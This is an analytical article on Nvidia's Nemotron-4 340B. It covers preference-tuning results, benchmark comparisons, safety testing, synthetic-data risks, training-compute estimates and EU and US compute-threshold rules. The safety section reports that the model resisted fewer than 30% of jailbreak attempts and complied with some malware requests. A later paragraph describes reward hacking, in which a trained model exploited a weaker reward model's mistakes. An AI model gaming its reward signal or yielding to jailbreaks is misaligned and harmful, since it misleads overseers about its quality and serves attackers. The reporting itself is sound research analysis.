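| IFEval (checkable instructions, per prompt) | 46.4 | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

The model scored higher on all metrics after three rounds of RPO than it had after DPO. Nvidia wrote that RPO "boosts all metrics uniformly", but the HumanEval score fell in the second round and the MT-Bench score fell in the third.

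The IFEval score rose by far the most, from 61.7 to 79.9, and nearly all of the gain came in the first round. This gain probably overstates the general improvement, because Nvidia took the formatting instructions for its synthetic prompts from the paper that introduced IFEval, so the model had trained on prompts similar to the test questions.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the new loss. The RPO set was almost twice as large as the DPO set and had looser quality filtering, and Nvidia didn't report results for another round of DPO on the same data. Sun and colleagues later made a fairer comparison by training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with each method on the same triplets. They used 340B Reward to compare each resulting model with the starting model. The DPO model won 82.2% of the time and the RPO model 80.9%, so RPO had no advantage over well-tuned DPO.

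Training on fresh responses and repeating the process helped more. When the model wrote new responses during training and Reward scored them immediately, RPO's win rate rose to 85.5%, and after three rounds it reached 93.8%. This supports Nvidia's decision in 2024 to run several rounds. But the study measures how highly Reward scores each method's responses, and a model with higher scores is not necessarily better for people.

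### Instruct against its rivals

Among the open models that Nvidia compared in June 2024, Instruct scored highest on Arena Hard, a test in which a language model grades answers to difficult user requests (54.2, against 48.1 for Qwen-2 72B). On HumanEval, a coding test, it scored 73.2, below Qwen-2 72B (86.0) and Llama 3 70B (81.7), a disappointing result for a much larger model trained on 800,000 code examples.

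Nvidia also had trained annotators compare Instruct with GPT-4-1106-preview, an OpenAI model from November 2023, on 136 prompts. Instruct won 28.19% of the comparisons, tied 46.57% and lost 25.24%. These percentages fit three ratings per prompt, or 408 in total, in which case Instruct had 115 wins and 103 losses, a lead of 12.

Even if all 408 ratings were independent, the 95% confidence interval for Instruct's lead would run from about −4 to +10 percentage points. Ratings of the same prompt are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. The result suggests that Instruct and GPT-4 were roughly level on these prompts, but doesn't show that Instruct was better. The results by category are even less certain, since some categories had fewer than ten prompts. GPT-4 scored higher on the two automatic conversation tests for which Nvidia lists both models.

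### Safety results

Nvidia tested Instruct with prompts from AEGIS, its own safety benchmark, and had a classifier label the responses safe or unsafe. The share of unsafe responses was very low, similar to Llama 3 70B's, and most of them concerned crime and controlled substances. Nvidia acknowledged that the classifier labels some safe responses unsafe and some unsafe ones safe, and said it had not yet measured how often this happens.

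Deliberate attacks were much more successful. In tests with Garak, a program that scans language models for vulnerabilities, Instruct resisted fewer than 30% of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. It also complied with some requests for malicious software. When asked leading questions, it gave confident wrong answers, such as denying that certain prime numbers were prime.

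### Risks of training on model outputs

Models that train repeatedly on their own output can deteriorate, a problem known as model collapse, but filtering the data helps a lot. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a checked subset of synthetic data worked much better than the unchecked whole, and sometimes better than the full human-written dataset. These later findings support Nvidia's use of answer checks and reward scores.

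But filtering for quality doesn't guarantee breadth. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that trained on accumulated synthetic math problems. The model got better at skills it was already good at, such as problems about money, and worse at skills it was weak in, such as algebra. Nvidia's pipeline carried a similar risk because its synthetic prompts were easier than real ones, and a fixed score threshold removes more dialogues on subjects that the model writing them handles badly. The real prompts and the math datasets would have partly offset this.

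Training also requires a good reward model. When Sun and colleagues replaced 340B Reward with a weaker reward model trained on its preferences, the weaker model's scores kept rising during training while 340B Reward's scores fell. The model being trained had learned to exploit the weaker reward model's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. Nvidia reports in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* that larger models do this increasingly often, especially when the reward model is smaller or less capable, so it built a new reward model from Ultra itself.

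Some traits may pass from teacher to student without being visible in the data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which a model told to be obsessed with cats wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers sometimes developed a preference for cats. The paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters. Whatever the cause, a reward model that scores only how good a response looks would have no basis for rejecting the numbers.

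### What remains of the recipe

Nvidia still has models write most of its fine-tuning data, but newer methods have largely replaced DPO and RPO. In *Llama-Nemotron*, two rounds of RPO with fresh responses raised a 49-billion-parameter model's Arena Hard score from 69.1 to 88.1, but Nvidia already preferred GRPO for the largest model. In GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, the model writes several responses to a prompt and learns from how each scores relative to the others.

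*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses the same simulated users and program-checked instructions as the 340B pipeline, but its reward model compares two responses in writing before scoring them, because Nvidia considers such models harder to exploit. Nvidia also still uses real prompts. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), it called one of its synthetic instruction-following sets noisy and added 60,000 examples with prompts from real users.

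The biggest change is that Nvidia's recent models learn mainly from the outputs of other developers' open models. The reasoning examples in Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) come from the Chinese models Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. While preparing data for Nemotron 3 Nano, Nvidia found that some teacher models occasionally produced nationalistic text, and it removed examples with phrases such as "our nation" or "our party".

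Nemotron 3.5 Super's post-training consists of SFT, reinforcement learning and a final stage in which specialized teachers rate the student's responses token by token. It has no separate DPO or RPO stage. The teachers are further-trained copies of the student. For Ultra, Nvidia ran this process twice, training new teachers from the improved student for the second round. It had similarly turned its first 340B student into a teacher in 2024.

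## Training compute and the debate over compute thresholds

Nearly all the computation used to train the 340B went into pretraining rather than fine-tuning. The European Union and some American states use the amount of computation in a model's training to decide which models need extra oversight. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Nvidia published enough detail for outsiders to calculate the 340B's total in two ways.

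### The pretraining run

Base is a Transformer, the standard design for language models. It has 96 layers, each with an attention step that lets every token draw on the tokens before it. The 96 attention heads in each layer share eight sets of stored vectors, which saves memory when the model generates text. Unlike Mixtral, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, Base uses all of them, so its compute is easy to estimate.

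Nvidia spread each copy of the model over 96 H100 chips. It divided the layers among 12 groups of eight chips, and the chips in each group shared the arithmetic for each layer. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, training began with 16 copies working on different text and ended with 64, or 6,144 chips. At full scale, the chips processed 9.4 million tokens every eight seconds.

For the last part of the 9 trillion tokens, Nvidia changed the data mix and more steeply reduced the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters. It wrote that this significantly improved the model but gave no scores from before the change. Nvidia added question-and-answer examples at this point to help Base with similar questions in evaluations, so these examples may have raised its benchmark scores more than its general ability.

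### Two estimates of the total

The usual estimate multiplies parameters by tokens by six. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four when the training software works out how to adjust the parameters:

6 × 340 billion × 9 trillion ≈ 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The other estimate, based on hardware, multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed (989 trillion operations per second for an H100) and the share of that peak they achieved, which was 41% to 42%. Nvidia gave these figures for the first 8 trillion tokens. The last row of the table assumes that training on the final trillion tokens ran at the same rate as the stage before it.

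| Tokens | H100 chips | Seconds per step | Days of computing | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 0.2 trillion | 1,536 | 10.3 | 7.6 | 0.04 × 10^25 |
| Next 0.2 trillion | 3,072 | 10.3 | 3.8 | 0.04 × 10^25 |
| Next 7.6 trillion | 6,144 | 8.0 | 74.6 | 1.61 × 10^25 |
| Last 1 trillion | 6,144 | 8.0 (assumed) | 9.8 | 0.21 × 10^25 |

The total is 1.90 × 10^25 FLOP over about 96 days, not counting interruptions. The first estimate is slightly lower because multiplying by six leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another in the attention steps. Based on the model's dimensions, this work adds about 0.08 × 10^25 FLOP, which brings the first estimate to 1.9 × 10^25 as well.

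Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks large models, also estimates that training Nemotron-4 340B took 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. It calculated this figure from the parameter and token counts, so the match confirms the arithmetic but isn't independent evidence, and the hardware estimate is the better check.

### The first open-weight model above 10^25

Nemotron-4 340B was very probably the first open-weight model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) reported that the largest downloadable model as of early April 2024 was Falcon-180B, at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta released Llama 3 70B later that month, and its 15 trillion training tokens imply about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

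Llama 3.1 405B, which Epoch AI estimates took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, was released on 23 July 2024, 39 days after Nemotron-4 340B. Epoch AI also found 22 models that it believes used less than 10^25 FLOP, though it can't rule out that they used more.

### What 10^25 means in the EU

EU lawmakers signed the AI Act on 13 June 2024, the day before Nvidia released the 340B. The Act imposes extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that are specific to the most capable models and could seriously affect the EU market, public safety or fundamental rights. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk.

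The provider of such a model must test it, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that open release doesn't remove these duties, though the duty to prevent theft is poorly suited to a model whose weights anyone may download.

Providers of smaller general-purpose models have lighter duties, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, even if the model is open source. For the 340B, this summary might reveal more than any safety test, because Nvidia has described the pretraining corpus only in broad terms.

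The duties began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A model offered as a free download counts as being on the market. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers need not retrain these older models where that is impossible or information about the training data is missing, but they must disclose and justify such gaps.

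A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the European Commission of its model. Nvidia would have a strong case because the legal test is whether a model matches or exceeds the most advanced ones, and the Commission applies it as of the time of notification, not of release. A 2024 model with a 4,096-token context is far behind the best models of late 2026. Nvidia would still have to provide the evidence, and presenting arguments wouldn't suspend its duties. It also couldn't argue that safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage systemic risk, not as proof that there is none.

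The Commission could not enforce any of this until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Shortly before that date, the EU amended the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category based on how people use the AI. It did not change the 10^25 threshold or the August 2027 deadline for older models.

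### The American line at 10^26

American rules have used a threshold ten times higher. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California adopted the same threshold in SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers that took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also uses it.

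Training the 340B took less than a fifth of that amount, so none of these rules would have covered it. By 2025, some models had exceeded the higher threshold. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok-3 with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

### The case for counting compute

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators can use training compute thresholds to pick out models for closer scrutiny, because developers know a model's training compute early, compute correlates with capability, and capability correlates with risk. They didn't think compute should determine which safety measures a developer must take.

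Developers have to reserve chips months ahead, so they can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, and the European Commission expects them to do so. It accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure. Nemotron-4 340B would still be above the 10^25 FLOP threshold even if the estimate of 1.8 × 10^25 were 30% too high.

Training compute is much harder for outsiders to estimate when a developer keeps its figures secret. For some models, Epoch AI has to infer compute from benchmark scores. When it tried this on models with known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which is above the EU's threshold, but the true figure is 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it. A threshold therefore depends on developers reporting their compute honestly.

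Whether compute tracks capability is less clear. The technical report's 2024 results for untuned models show why:

| Model | Training FLOP | MMLU | HumanEval | BIG-Bench Hard | ARC-Challenge | Winogrande | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4-340B-Base | 1.8 × 10^25 | 81.1 | 57.3 | 85.4 | 94.3 | 89.5 | 90.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 79.5 | 48.2 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 85.3 | 88.0 |
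| Qwen-2 72B | 3.0 × 10^24 | 84.2 | 64.6 | 82.4 | 68.9 | 85.1 | 87.6 |

Base beat Llama 3 70B on all six tests with almost three times the compute, as the theory predicts. But Qwen-2 72B beat Base on MMLU and HumanEval with a sixth of the compute. Base led Qwen-2 in the three right-hand columns, which cover grade-school science and common sense. Its large lead on ARC-Challenge is suspect, though, because Qwen-2's 68.9 is so far below the other scores that it probably comes from a different way of running the test.

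Nvidia doesn't seem to have wasted compute by making the model too large for its data. It trained the model on about 26 tokens per parameter, and DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that roughly 20 made the best use of a fixed amount of compute. Alibaba's advantage on MMLU and HumanEval more likely came from its training data, which a FLOP count doesn't measure.

The link between capability and risk is the hardest to judge from this release, because none of these benchmarks measures the ability to do harm. Risk also depends on how many people can use a model, and by that measure Qwen-2 72B was riskier than Nemotron-4 340B, even though it fell below the EU's compute threshold. It is much smaller, so far more people could run it, including people with bad intentions.

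### Objections to a fixed number

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changing too fast to support a fixed threshold. Small models kept outperforming much larger ones, and developers kept finding ways to improve models after pretraining. She recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

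As training methods improve, developers can train more capable models with the same amount of compute. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. If that pace held, a developer in December 2026 could match Base with about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, a thirteenth of what Nvidia used. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would then miss new models as capable as those it covered in 2024.

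Reasoning models cause another problem for compute thresholds, because they can perform better by computing for longer before they answer. For this reason, Epoch AI would not estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 from its benchmark scores. The Commission counts reinforcement learning and other fine-tuning before release, but not the compute used later to answer users, so two models with the same total can differ widely in what they can do. LexisNexis' legal analysis *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists distillation as a further weakness of thresholds, along with efficiency gains and reinforcement learning.

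Defenders can reply that a threshold is only a first filter. The EU's rules allow for mistakes in both directions, since a provider can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. This is a good answer as long as there are few enough doubtful cases for the Commission to examine each one.

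In mid-2024, flagging the 340B for a closer look would have been reasonable, because its weights were public and Instruct was roughly level with a seven-month-old version of GPT-4 in Nvidia's human comparison. The compute filter would, however, have wrongly missed Qwen-2 72B. By late 2026, flagging the 340B had also become a mistake because much better models were freely available, but the presumption still covers it.

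### Does synthetic data count?

A developer can also use a great deal of compute to produce a model's training data. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider must count the compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't public, including examples it discards. If it generates 100 answers and keeps the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100.

This makes almost no difference to the 340B's own total. Suppose each of the 1.46 million alignment examples contained 1,000 generated tokens and Nvidia discarded nine examples for every one it kept. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so even if the 340B had generated all of it, it would have used about 10^22 FLOP, roughly 0.05% of its pretraining compute.

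For a small model trained on the 340B's outputs, generation could cost far more than training. Take a model with 8 billion parameters that trains once on a trillion tokens written by Instruct:

- Training: 6 × 8 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP
- Generating the data: 2 × 340 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 6.8 × 10^23 FLOP

Generation takes 14 times as much compute as training, but the total is far below 10^25. Instruct would have to generate almost 15 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. Generation compute also doesn't count toward the 10^23 threshold that the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models, which includes only compute that directly updates the parameters.

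The guidelines also exclude the compute used to generate public synthetic data, because a developer may be unable to tell such data from other public text. A company could therefore lower its compute total by publishing its synthetic data, without changing the model.

The Commission also excludes the compute used to train the teacher model. None of the 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Nvidia used to train Base counts toward a student model's total, however much the student learns from Base. Without this exclusion, every small model trained on the outputs of a large one would start above the threshold. But the exclusion also means that a FLOP count misses much of what makes synthetic data valuable, as does the Commission's exclusion of the compute used to train reward models.

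Developers who modify the 340B itself take on a provider's duties only if they use more than a third of its original training compute. That third is about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, twice what Alibaba used to train Qwen-2 72B from scratch.

### Pressure to raise the threshold

In Europe, political pressure has mostly been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for these models, also supported revising it.

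The Commission made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for 2026 but gave low priority to work on the other criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). This ordering is unfortunate if compute is becoming a worse guide to capability. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, although dozens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months.

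A higher threshold would reduce the Commission's workload and probably free the 340B from the presumption, but efficient models already below the current threshold would remain outside it. The Commission can raise the threshold without a new law. The change would take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objected within three months, a period that either can extend by another three.
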